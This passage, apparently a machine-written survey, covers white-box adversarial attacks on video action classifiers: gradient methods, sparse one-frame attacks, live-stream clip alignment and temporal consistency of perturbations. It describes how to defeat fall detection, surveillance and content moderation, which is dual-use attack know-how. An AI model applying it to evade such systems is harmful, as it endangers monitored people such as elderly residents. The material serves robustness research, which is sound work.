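# White-box adversarial attacks on real-time video classifiers and the consistency of perturbations across frames

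## Video classifiers, live streams and the attacker with full access

A video classifier takes a short run of frames and labels the action in them, such as "bowling" or "applying lipstick". Nearly all video classifiers today are deep neural networks. As with networks that label still images, small, carefully computed changes to the pixels can often make them return a wrong label, even though a person watching would see the same scene. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They studied images first. Video is more complicated because the label may depend on how the frames follow one another, and because the software behind a live camera has to cut a continuous stream into short pieces at points that an outsider cannot see.

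Video classifiers have some serious uses. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane et al., 2019) lists fall detection in elderly care, surveillance, and self-driving cars that have to interpret what pedestrians are doing. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin et al., 2026) adds content moderation, where the attacker wants a forbidden video to pass.

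### From stream to label

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) write a classifier as a function F(X) = y. The input X = [x₁, …, x_T] is a clip with a fixed number T of frames, each with H rows and W columns of pixels and C colour channels. The output y holds one score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. C3D, a network used throughout the literature on attacks, takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours. Its input therefore has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values, and an attacker may change every one of them slightly.

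A camera produces a continuous stream of frames, which a live system usually cuts into clips with a sliding window. The window has three settings: its length l, the stride o between the starts of consecutive clips, and the starting frame s. The first clip covers frames s to s + l − 1, and the jth clip begins at frame s + (j − 1)o. If the stride equals the length, the clips lie end to end. A shorter stride makes them overlap, which Li and colleagues describe as common.

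*Towards Context-Aware Clinical Motion Understanding in Daily Living at Home* (2026) covers freezing of gait, in which a walking patient is suddenly unable to step forward. Its system classifies a two-second window every half second, so neighbouring windows share 75% of their content and each moment falls into four windows. The median freeze lasts 0.9 seconds, so it appears in several windows and fills more of some than of others. Accuracy stayed broadly stable for most models when the researchers lengthened the interval between windows to 1 and 1.5 seconds, so a designer has some freedom in choosing it.

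The classifier scores every class for each clip, and as the window moves, these scores form one curve per class. The system smooths the curves to remove noise and uses the result to identify the current action. An attacker therefore has to do more than cause a single wrong label, because smoothing may remove the effect of one misclassified clip between correctly classified neighbours. Accordingly, Li and colleagues say that an attacker fools a live system by forcing a low score for the true class in each window.

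Published accuracy figures mostly come from an easier test, using videos already trimmed to the action they show. *Skarimva* (2026), a study of models that classify moving skeletons instead of pixels, points out that this is unrealistic for a live camera, where nobody knows beforehand when an action begins or ends. In its experiment with continuous windows from random starting positions, accuracy fell slightly, and the loss grew as the windows got shorter.

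### How models combine frames

The simplest way to build a video classifier is to reuse an image classifier. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type for images, extracts features from each frame separately. A recurrent layer, usually an LSTM, then processes these features in order, keeping a memory of earlier frames. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) built such a model to compare it with other architectures in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*. Their model used every fifth frame of 25-frames-per-second video and trained on 25 of these frames at a time, so each input spanned five seconds.

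A second family of video classifiers extends convolution into time. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) introduced C3D in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. They explained that a two-dimensional filter applied to a stack of frames outputs a flat image, which loses the order of the frames after the first layer, while a three-dimensional filter outputs another stack. C3D has eight convolutional layers of 3 × 3 × 3 filters. Its first pooling layer shrinks each frame but keeps the number of frames, to preserve the temporal signal through the early layers.

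Carreira and Zisserman's I3D is a deeper network of the same kind. They took a trained image classifier and "inflated" it, repeating each 2D filter N times along the time axis and dividing its weights by N. A video that repeats one image then produces the same response as that image did in the original network. Training on real video starts from these inflated weights.

Two-stream models use one network for colour frames and another for optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. The model then merges the two networks' predictions. The full version of I3D, a two-stream model, reached 74.2% accuracy on the Kinetics dataset, against 71.1% for its colour half alone, but it must compute the flow before it can start classifying. Li and colleagues gave this as a reason to attack C3D instead, which they called the state of the art among networks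 that don't use flow. That overstated C3D's standing even in 2019. In Carreira and Zisserman's comparison, a close variant of C3D scored 56.1% on Kinetics, while the colour half of I3D, which doesn't need flow either, scored 68.4% when trained from scratch on the same data. C3D is convenient and well studied, but results on it may not carry over to stronger models. Pony and colleagues attacked the colour half of I3D, using clips of 90 frames.

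Video transformers, the newest family, cut a clip into small pieces called tokens. They then use self-attention to update each token with a weighted mixture of the others, across both space and time. *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) reports that they now beat CNNs on the standard benchmarks, and *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) lists VideoPrism, InternVideo2, UniFormerV2 and V-JEPA 2 among the leading models. Older designs remain in use. *Effects of Different Attention Mechanisms Applied on 3D Models in Video Classification* (2026) uses 3D convolution, citing its ease of use and independence from optical flow, and the 30 classifiers that Plinskiy and colleagues collected range from C3D to InternVideo2.

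Models also differ in which frames they keep. The sampling interval is the gap between kept frames within a window, whereas the stride is how far the whole window moves each time. A gesture recogniser in Intel's OpenVINO toolkit takes 8 frames at 15 frames a second. The kitchen-action system in *JFAA* (2026), which builds on V-JEPA 2.1, takes 32 frames at 8 frames a second.

| Model | Frames in one clip | Time covered |
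|---|---|---|
| OpenVINO gesture model | 8, at 15 a second | about 0.5 s |
| C3D | 16 consecutive, at 25 a second | 0.64 s |
| I3D, in training | 64 consecutive, at 25 a second | 2.56 s |
| *JFAA* | 32, at 8 a second | 4 s |
| CNN with LSTM, in training | 25, every fifth frame at 25 a second | 5 s |

An attacker who alters every frame of a stream wastes most of the effort if the model samples frames at long intervals. With the CNN and LSTM above, four out of five altered frames never reach the network. Large models also tend to combine several clips from one video. The evaluation in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses eight segments of 16 frames for each Kinetics video, and four segments of 32 frames for each video of hand gestures. This works for a finished recording, but on a live stream the later segments have not happened yet. A live system can also save work by reusing features. In *Temporal Relational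 Reasoning in Videos*, Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017) ran a classifier on a webcam feed and kept the features of recent frames in a queue, so that each frame passed through the CNN only once.

### Three datasets and the order of frames

Most experiments on attacking video classifiers use one of three datasets. UCF-101 contains 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 human actions. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) observed in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that these clips come from only about 2,500 source videos, and that seven clips show the same person brushing their hair in one recording, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Their dataset, Kinetics-400, has 400 action classes and 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video.

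Jester is a collection of hand gestures. Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, in *The Jester Dataset*, asked 1,376 crowd workers to film themselves in front of a computer camera, and obtained 148,092 three-second clips in 27 classes, two of which are catch-all categories for people who are sitting still or doing something else. Qualcomm, which now hosts the data, lists 118,562 clips for training, 14,787 for validation and 14,743 unlabelled ones for testing. (Li and colleagues give 148,092 as the size of their training set, which is the total for the whole collection and looks like a slip.)

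UCF-101, Jester and Kinetics differ in how much the order of frames matters. A single frame of a UCF-101 clip is often enough to identify the action. Many Jester gestures come in pairs that differ only in direction, such as pushing the hand in and pushing it out, and a clip of a hand turning clockwise shows it turning counterclockwise when played backwards. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference by comparing two classifiers that used the same image network and the same eight frames. One averaged the frame features, which ignores their order, and the other combined them in order. Using the order raised accuracy from 85.41% to 95.31% on Jester and from 82.69% to 83.83% on UCF-101, but made practically no difference on a 200-class version of Kinetics (63.34% against 63.18%). Their order-sensitive model did as well on UCF-101 when trained on shuffled frames as when trained on ordered ones.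 Their explanation is that a YouTube clip usually shows an activity already under way, whereas a crowd worker records one gesture with a clear beginning and end.

Later models behave similarly. In *VidConv* (2022), reversing the frames of Kinetics clips hardly lowered the accuracy of any model tested, and shuffling them lowered it by about three points for two transformers and almost not at all for two other models. The losses were clearer on Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects. *What Happens When* (2025) found that video question-answering models kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after shuffling. An attack that succeeds on UCF-101 or Kinetics may therefore have fooled only a classifier that relies on appearance.

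Jester's gestures also differ in how much they depend on motion. Materzynska and colleagues, who made the dataset, count five of them as static, meaning that one frame could be enough to recognise them, and "Shaking Hand" is one of the five. Li and colleagues chose that class as a test case because no other gesture has a similar movement, and they interpret their results on it as evidence about motion. That evidence is weaker if the gesture can be recognised from a single frame.

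### Perturbations, budgets and access

The perturbation, δ = [δ₁, …, δ_T] in the notation above, is the set of values that the attacker adds to the pixels, with one layer for each frame. The classifier receives X + δ instead of X. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label of X + δ is anything other than the label of X. A targeted attack succeeds only if the label is a particular wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. Li and colleagues use "target class" differently, to mean the class whose clips the attacker wants misclassified, for example "applying lipstick". Their attack is untargeted in the ordinary sense, because they accept any wrong label.

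Without a limit on δ, called the budget, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could paint over the video. Plinskiy and colleagues cap the change at 8/255 of the pixel range, so no colour value moves by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Li and colleagues allow 10 steps. Pony and colleagues set no such cap and instead include the size of the perturbation in the quantity their attack minimises. A cap on single pixels does not limit how the perturbation changes over time. A perturbation can be +8 over the whole picture in one frame and −8 in the next, and remain within budget while the screen visibly flickers.

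White-box access means that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. The attacker can therefore run the network on their own computer and calculate how the scores respond to a small change in each of the 602,112 input values, which a gradient attack needs to know. Li and colleagues also give their attacker the training data. They defend this strong assumption by saying that theirs was one of the first studies of live video.

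### What full access leaves out

An attacker who edits a stored file has the whole video and as much time as needed, so the perturbation can fit that recording exactly. Some early attacks assumed even more. Li and colleagues describe how Hosseini and colleagues attacked a Google service that classified a video by the first frame of every second, and assumed they knew which frame came first.

Li and colleagues consider an attacker who alters a live stream, either by intercepting it between camera and classifier or by planting malware there. This attacker must perturb each frame as it passes, without seeing the frames that follow. An attacker who wants to hide an elderly resident's fall, for example, does not know when or in front of which camera it will happen, and so has to perturb the video all the time. The perturbation must also leave the labels of other actions intact, or the operators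 will notice a run of strange results. Li and colleagues argue that playing old footage instead would be impractical, because the replacement would have to run on many cameras for long periods, and the people and weather in it would not match. They concede that briefly delaying the video could give the attacker time to tailor a perturbation to a specific action, though the delay would not reveal where the classifier's clips begin.

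A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, the window length and the stride, but not the frame on which the first clip starts, because that depends on when the system began dividing the stream. C3D takes 16-frame clips, so if they lie end to end, there are 16 possible alignments. A 16-frame perturbation repeated along the stream lines up with the clips in only one of them. In the other 15 it tends to lose strength, which Li and colleagues call the boundary effect. Overlapping clips make alignment harder still. At a stride of 8, every frame belongs to two clips, and the twelfth frame of one is the fourth frame of the next, so even an attacker who knew the starting frame could not line the perturbation up with both.

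## Computing a perturbation from gradients and choosing which frames carry it

A white-box attacker has the easiest task with a single recorded clip. Attacks on live streams use the same calculation under worse conditions.

### The loss and a single signed step

The attacker first needs a loss, J(X, y), which measures how badly the classifier does on a clip X with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to y. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

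The gradient of the loss with respect to the clip contains one derivative for every pixel value in every frame. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes all the derivatives in one pass backwards from the loss through the layers, which takes about as much computation as classifying the clip a few times.

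The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for still images, uses only the signs of these derivatives:

x′ₜ = xₜ + ε · sign(∂J/∂xₜ)

Here xₜ is frame t and ε is the budget for each pixel. The attack adds ε to every pixel value where the derivative of the loss is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

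A small linear example shows what happens when the attacker uses fewer frames. Suppose a clip has two frames of two pixels each, a and b in the first and c and d in the second, and the score of the correct class is

score = 0.5a − 0.2b + 0.3c + 0.1d

The attacker lowers the score by decreasing a, c and d and increasing b. Changing each pixel by the limit of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.11. The absolute weights in the first frame add up to 0.7, so getting the same fall from that frame alone requires changing each of its pixels by 0.11 / 0.7, or about 0.157. The second frame alone would require 0.275. An attacker can therefore alter fewer frames by changing them more, and how much more depends on the frame. If the limit of 0.1 is strict, the attacker can't compensate this way, and altering the first frame alone lowers the score by only 0.07, which may not be enough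 to change the label.

### Repeating the step

Real networks are not linear, so the derivatives at the clean clip are accurate only near it, and many may change sign after a full-sized step. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used 30 steps of size ε/30. After each step, the attack clipped the pixels to the valid range of 0 to 255, then clipped the perturbation so that no pixel was more than ε from its original value. The second clipping has no effect here, since 30 steps of ε/30 cannot add up to more than ε. The disadvantage of such small steps is that a pixel changes by the full ε only if its derivative has the same sign at all 30 steps.

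Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes larger steps, so it needs the second clipping, called the projection, to keep pixels within their limits. With steps of ε/4, for example, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, reverse when its derivative changes sign, and still have enough steps left to reach the opposite limit. PGD also usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

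MI-FGSM adds momentum. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

g ← μg + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the running total. The factor μ, often 1, sets how much of the previous total carries into each step. If a pixel's normalised derivative is 0.4 at one step and −0.1 at the next, I-FGSM moves the pixel up and then down. With μ = 1, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.3, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up twice. Plinskiy and colleagues include both methods in their benchmark and run each for 20 steps.

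FGSM and its successors treat a clip as one long list of numbers, with no special handling of time, so any pattern over time in the perturbation comes from the way the network combines frames.

### Trading size against loss

Instead of fixing a budget, an attacker can put a price on the size of the perturbation and minimise

λ‖δ‖ − J(X + δ, y)

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of size and λ is the price. A high λ gives small perturbations that may fail, and a low λ gives reliable ones that may be visible. For a targeted attack the loss enters with a plus sign and with the attacker's chosen label in place of y, so that minimising the whole expression makes that label more likely. Nothing in this form guarantees a limit on any single pixel, which makes the results hard to compare with those of capped attacks.

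Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, used the penalty form and minimised it with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. Their loss was log(1 − p), which they call cross-entropy although it behaves differently. If the network classifies a clip correctly with p = 0.99, lowering its raw score for that class initially raises ordinary cross-entropy at a rate of only 0.01 per unit, but raises log(1 − p) at a rate of 0.99. This difference matters for the penalty form because the loss has to outweigh the penalty. It matters much less for FGSM, which discards the size of each derivative.

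Wei and colleagues tuned λ on the training set and then kept it constant. *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for tuning by switching between two goals. The method only raises the loss while the label is still correct, and only shrinks the perturbation once the label is wrong.

### What the gradient must pass through

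The attacker changes the frames of the recording, but the network receives a processed version of them. In the pipeline of Plinskiy and colleagues, software decodes the video, samples frames into clips, resizes and crops them, and normalises the colours before classification. To get gradients for the original pixels, the attacker has to continue the backward pass through all of these stages.

Most stages are simple. Normalising subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, which changes the scale of the gradient but not its signs. It also changes the scale of the budget. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the original pixels corresponds to 0.125 on the normalised ones, and an attacker who overlooks this will use either a quarter of the intended strength or four times as much as intended. When the software shrinks a frame, each new pixel is a weighted average of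 old ones, and the backward pass distributes the derivative among the old pixels by the same weights. Pixels outside the crop have a derivative of zero.

Frame sampling discards whole frames, much as cropping discards parts of an image. A frame that the model skips has a gradient of exactly zero, so FGSM leaves it unchanged, which is the right result if the attacker knows which frames the model keeps. Choosing the frames is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so the gradient indicates how to alter the kept frames but not what would happen if the model kept others.

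Optical flow is harder. Two common ways of computing it, TV-L1 and Farnebäck's method, do not provide derivatives in any easy form. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, got round this by using FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow and that backpropagation can pass through like any other. They attacked the motion half of a two-stream model, which takes 11 frames, computes the 10 flow fields between neighbours, and classifies those. If Fₜ is the flow from frame t to frame t + 1, the gradient for a frame in the middle of the clip has two parts:

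∂J/∂xₜ = (∂J/∂Fₜ₋₁)(∂Fₜ₋₁/∂xₜ) + (∂J/∂Fₜ)(∂Fₜ/∂xₜ)

Changing a frame that lies between two others alters the apparent motion both into and out of it. The first and last frames appear in only one flow field, so each has a single term.

On UCF-101, this model classified 74.01% of clean clips correctly. One signed step with a budget of 0.005, about 1.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale if the figure is a share of the pixel range, lowered that to 25.74%. Inkawhich and colleagues also gave the perturbed clips to classifiers that used the older flow methods, with FlowNet2 and its classifier as the surrogate model. At 0.005, accuracy fell only from 69.61% to 65.34% with TV-L1 and from 68.94% to 68.26% with Farnebäck's method. At 0.035, it fell to 29.76% and 28.01%, respectively. A differentiable substitute therefore gives the attacker a usable gradient, but the perturbation has to be much stronger. Pony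 and colleagues regard the flow half of I3D as easier to influence than the other half.

### Ranking frames by their gradients

An attacker who wants to alter only some frames can also use the gradient to choose them. Inkawhich and colleagues define the saliency of a frame as the average absolute derivative over its pixels. In the linear example, the saliency is 0.35 for the first frame and 0.2 for the second. This ranking is sensible because the effect of a signed step on one frame is, to a first approximation, ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives in that frame.

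Their attack alters the most salient frame, checks the classifier's label, and moves to the next frame in the saliency ranking if the label is still correct. One version uses the gradient of the clean clip throughout, while another recomputes the gradient and the ranking after every failure.

| Attack | Accuracy at budget 0.005 | Frames altered | Accuracy at budget 0.035 | Frames altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
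| All frames in one step | 25.74% | 11 | 12.90% | 11 |
| Frame by frame, original gradient | 25.25% | 2.44 | 11.08% | 2.75 |
| Frame by frame, new gradient each time | 3.80% | 2.94 | 0.08% | 2.07 |

The frame counts are averages over successful attacks. Altering two or three frames works slightly better than altering all 11 with the same gradient, partly because the frame-by-frame attack checks the label after each frame and stops at the first success. This gives it up to 11 chances per clip, while the single-step attack has one. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that noise present in one frame and absent from the next also has an effect of its own, which is plausible for a model that classifies estimated motion.

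Recomputing the gradient made far more difference than the number of frames. In one rowing clip, which the classifier had labelled correctly with 99.79% confidence, the attack altered three frames with the original gradient and two with new gradients. Across all budgets, nearly 60% of successes with the original gradient and over 40% with new gradients required only one frame. The share is lower with new gradients because that version also succeeds on many harder clips, which need more frames. Both versions alter the first frame in exactly the same way, so single frames are equally effective in both.

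Xu and colleagues also rank frames by gradients, but they take the gradients at the feature maps of the convolutional layers. They add frames in order of importance until the selected frames account for 30% of the total weight, or 40% for a targeted attack. In a 16-frame clip, reaching 30% takes at most five frames. They report a "sparse rate" of 82% for C3D on UCF-101 and define it as the percentage of perturbed frames. That would be more than five frames, so the figure must be the percentage left clean, which means the attack altered about three frames in 16.

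This method reduced the average number of iterations on C3D from 144 to 114 and the mean perturbation from 0.138 to 0.099, compared with the method of Wei and colleagues, which picks frames without using the model. Both methods fooled the classifier every time. In targeted attacks, the number of iterations fell only from 347 to 329. Xu and colleagues explain this smaller reduction by noting that targeted attacks take longer and that the important frames change as the perturbation grows. This agrees with the table above, where the ranking from the clean clip was much less useful than an updated one.

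An attacker without gradients can rank frames by removing them. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) masks one frame at a time and observes how the classifier's output changes, which takes one run of the classifier per frame. Xu and colleagues object that deleting a whole frame is a large change, so its effect does not precisely indicate the effect of a small change.

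### A penalty that empties whole frames

Wei and colleagues wanted the optimisation itself to find a perturbation that left most frames untouched. They measured size with the l₂,₁ norm:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂

For each frame, ‖δₜ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm adds these values across frames. The ordinary l₂ norm instead sums the squared changes over the whole clip and takes a single square root.

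In the linear example, suppose the attacker wants to lower the score by 0.11 with the smallest possible perturbation. Under the l₂ norm, the best solution spreads the change over all four pixels in proportion to their weights, giving −0.141 and +0.056 in the first frame and −0.085 and −0.028 in the second. Its size is 0.176, compared with 0.204 for a perturbation of the first frame alone. Under the l₂,₁ norm, the spread-out perturbation has size 0.152 + 0.089 = 0.241, while the perturbation of the first frame alone still has size 0.204. The smallest perturbation therefore leaves the second frame unchanged.

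This happens because the two norms penalize the first small change to a clean frame differently. Under l₂, if other frames already carry large changes, a tiny change to a clean frame barely increases the square root of the total. Under l₂,₁, each frame has its own square root, so even the first tiny change adds λ per unit of change to the penalty. Altering a clean frame therefore lowers the objective only if the gradient of the loss in that frame has a length greater than λ. The pixels within an altered frame share one square root, so the penalty removes whole frames instead of scattered pixels.

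The square root has no derivative at zero, so Wei and colleagues got undefined values when they started from a perturbation of zero. They instead started with every value at 0.0001. In their examples, the perturbation then fell almost to zero in the later frames. To leave some frames completely unchanged, they also used a temporal mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the perturbation frame by frame. The attacker sets the mask in advance, and Wei and colleagues let only the first frames of the clip carry a perturbation.

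### How a recurrent network carries an early change forward

Wei and colleagues attacked CNNs with a recurrent layer, which at frame t computes a new memory hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) from the old memory and the current frame. Changing the first frame changes h₁ and every later memory, even if the later frames are clean, while changing the last frame affects only the last memory. Perturbing early frames is therefore more effective, and the perturbations shrank over time even under the l₂ norm, which does not encourage leaving whole frames unperturbed.

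One experiment on UCF-101 used 40-frame clips and reduced the number of perturbed frames step by step. The fooling rate is the percentage of perturbed videos that the classifier misclassifies.

| Perturbed frames out of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

The trade-off is the same as in the linear example but much steeper. Going from 40 altered frames to one raised the mean perturbation by a factor of almost 28, and the attack still lost two fifths of its successes. Wei and colleagues do not state whether the mean covers the whole clip or only the altered frames. If it covers all 40 frames, a mean of 1.93 with only one frame altered would put the average change in that frame at about 77 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. They report that the altered frame looked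 the same as the clean one, so the mean probably covers only the altered frames. They judged visibility by looking at examples themselves and did not test it on viewers.

Altering fewer frames also saves time. One iteration took 2.85 seconds for all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one frame. Wei and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on a shortened video and inserted the result at the start of the full one. Here they returned to the l₂ norm, because the l₂,₁ norm would have removed the perturbation from the later frames of the short video too, leaving less of it to carry forward.

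A perturbation's effect fades over the clean frames that follow, at a rate that depends on the network's type of memory. In one of four examples where only the first eight frames were perturbed, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again. By a rough calculation, if 95% of a disturbance survives each frame, about 19% is left after 32 clean frames, but at 80% per frame less than 0.1% is left. Plain recurrent layers lack the gates that let LSTM and GRU layers keep information for long periods. When Wei and colleagues perturbed the first 20 of 40 frames, they fooled the LSTM and the GRU every time and the plain recurrent network 95.2% of the time.

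A network that averaged the features of all frames, and so had no memory, still gave the wrong label in 87.3% of cases. Carrying a change forward from frame to frame therefore helps the attack but is not necessary when half the frames are altered, because a strong enough change to half of them also shifts the average. Perturbations computed on the averaging network fooled the LSTM more often (96.8%) than the averaging network itself, so the LSTM was easier to fool even with perturbations not designed to exploit its memory.

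### One-frame attacks on convolutional networks

It was unclear whether changing a single frame could fool networks such as I3D, which have no recurrent memory. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) reported success rates of 99.5% to 100% on I3D with one changed frame. Their method, DeepSAVA, adds noise to the frame and warps it by moving its pixels slightly. It chooses the frame by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which frame to try next. In a test on 100 videos, this search fooled the classifiers as often as trying every frame did, and took 16 seconds per video instead of 70.

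Noise accounted for only a small part of the attack's success. On the first frame of UCF-101 clips, noise alone fooled I3D 10.1% of the time, warping alone 30.0%, and the two together 47.6%. Searching for the best frame raised the combined attack's success rate to 99.9%. Mu and colleagues did not report noise alone on the best frame, so their results do not show how well an ordinary gradient perturbation would work on a well-chosen frame. On a CNN with an LSTM, the search raised success only from 56.2% to 57.2%, close to the 59.7% that Wei and colleagues reported for one frame. The search mostly picked frames near the beginning, as expected for a network that carries early changes forward.

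The near-perfect figure for I3D also depends on how much distortion is allowed. Mu and colleagues measured distortion with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. The attack succeeded 96.2% of the time with an SSIM limit of 0.96, but only 35.4% with a stricter limit of 0.98. The I3D network they attacked was also only 71.2% accurate on UCF-101 by their own report, about as accurate as the colour half of I3D was on the much harder Kinetics.

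Hwang and colleagues perturbed each frame position separately to find the most vulnerable one, then attacked it. They used only additive noise, computed with I-FGSM, and tested 4,000 Kinetics videos on three convolutional networks with 32-frame clips.

| Network | Most vulnerable positions | Fooling rate at ±2 | at ±8 | at ±16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 3, 7, 11, … 31 | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 1, 5, 9, … 29 | 73% | 96% | 98% |
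| ir-CSN | all, somewhat more at the ends | 60% | 91% | 97% |

In I3D and SlowFast, only every fourth frame is highly vulnerable, and Hwang and colleagues traced this to how the networks save computation. The first filter in their version of I3D covers five frames and moves two frames at a time, and the pooling layer after it skips every second result, leaving one set of features for every four frames. The average sizes of the filter's weights for the five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. About half the weight falls on the fifth frame, so perturbing that frame is far more effective than perturbing its neighbours. SlowFast has two branches, one that uses every frame and one that uses every fourth, and the vulnerable frames are exactly those that enter both. The network ir-CSN skips no frames in its first layers, and even its least vulnerable frame position gave a fooling rate of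 75.4% with a perturbation limit of ±16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Hwang and colleagues also applied Wei and colleagues' method to I3D and fooled it 81% of the time. Mu and colleagues, who let that method alter only the first frame, got 10%. The two groups used different versions of I3D, different data and different limits on the perturbation, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong. But in Hwang and colleagues' I3D, every fourth frame is highly vulnerable and the first isn't one of them. If other versions of I3D share this pattern, attacking only the first frame underestimates how well a one-frame attack can work.

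Researchers disagree about whether sparsity makes a perturbation harder to notice. Pony and colleagues consider it undesirable because a single odd frame looks unnatural to a viewer and is easy for a detector that examines frames one by one to find. Hwang and colleagues asked 15 people to compare original and perturbed videos. Most participants noticed the stronger perturbations when they saw the altered frame as a still picture for two seconds. When they watched the three-second video, in which that frame lasts 33 or 40 milliseconds, they reported a difference less often than for pairs of identical videos. The test used only four source videos, but it answers the objection about viewers. It doesn't address automatic detectors, which can examine a frame for any length of time. Mu and colleagues found that noise may not survive video compression before it reaches the classifier, whereas warping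 withstood short compression in their experiments.

White-box tests of few-frame attacks on video transformers are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The benchmark of Plinskiy and colleagues includes many transformers, but none of its 14 attacks is designed to alter only a few frames. *RLVS* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose key frames, but for an attacker who cannot see inside the model. Recent overviews still rely on older work for white-box attacks. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes the methods of Wei and colleagues and of Mu and colleagues, and *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also cites Wei and colleagues.

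The architecture alone is not enough to predict the result of such a test. Self-attention across time can pass a change in one frame directly to any other, without the fading seen in recurrent networks. But if a transformer forms each token from two consecutive frames, one altered frame in a 16-frame clip enters only an eighth of the tokens, and attention may give those tokens little weight.

### When the attacker does not know which frames the model keeps

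Everything so far assumes that the attacker knows each frame's position in the clip. Without that knowledge, attacks that alter only a few frames lose more effectiveness than attacks that alter every frame. If an attack alters a single frame and the model skips it, the attack has no effect, however strong the perturbation. Altering every frame avoids this problem because each frame the model keeps carries some of the perturbation.

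The attacker can work out from SlowFast's first layers that every fourth position in a clip is vulnerable, but not which frames of the stream will land in those positions. A single altered frame has a one in four chance of landing in one. If the software also drops every second frame before building the clip, only one frame of the stream in eight is both kept and highly vulnerable. To be sure of hitting a vulnerable position, Hwang and colleagues alter four frames per clip instead of one, which covers every possible starting point. The problem is smaller for ir-CSN because every position is vulnerable.

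In a recurrent network, a shift of one frame can ruin the attack. Suppose the clips lie end to end and the attacker alters the frame they expect to be first in each. If the clips actually start one frame later, each altered frame is the last frame of the previous clip, and the change has no later frames in that clip to spread to.

When a system combines the scores of several clips, altering one frame affects only the clips that contain it. This offers little protection when the attacker knows where all the clips begin. Inkawhich and colleagues averaged the scores of all the non-overlapping clips in each video, which raised clean accuracy to 80.96%. They then attacked one clip after another until the average gave a wrong label, which reduced accuracy to 3.91% at their smallest budget. On a live stream, the attacker cannot go back and alter another frame if the first attempt fails.

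## What it means for a perturbation to be consistent across frames

An attacker who alters every frame has to decide how the perturbation on one frame should relate to that on the next. Researchers often want a perturbation to be "temporally consistent", but they use this phrase for four different properties.

Some researchers call a perturbation consistent when every frame carries the same pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018), the earlier version of the live-stream study described above, built such a perturbation by computing a single perturbation frame and repeating it 16 times. Others mean temporal smoothness, where the pattern may change but only slightly from one frame to the next. Motion consistency means that the pattern moves with the objects it lies on, as if painted on them. Offset tolerance means that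 the perturbation works wherever the classifier's clips begin. Sameness and smoothness depend only on the perturbation, but motion consistency also depends on the video, and offset tolerance also depends on the classifier.

Feature consistency is how similar the classifier's internal representations of neighbouring frames are, so it is a property of the model's response rather than of the perturbation. If the network's first layer averages frames in pairs, for example, offsets of +2 on one frame and −2 on the next cancel out, so the perturbation flickers strongly but leaves the features unchanged. Some attacks target these responses directly with feature-level losses.

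### Four frames with one offset each

Suppose an attacker adds the same brightness offset to every pixel in a frame, with a separate offset for each of a clip's four frames, and repeats the four offsets along the stream. Smoothness can be measured as the mean absolute change in offset from each frame to the next, including from the last frame back to the first. Pony and colleagues average this measure over three colour channels and call it roughness.

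A useful first check for offset tolerance is to compare the perturbation with a copy of itself shifted by one frame, because the classifier receives that copy when it is one frame out of sync. Li and colleagues define the normalised correlation of two perturbations as their inner product after scaling each to length 1.

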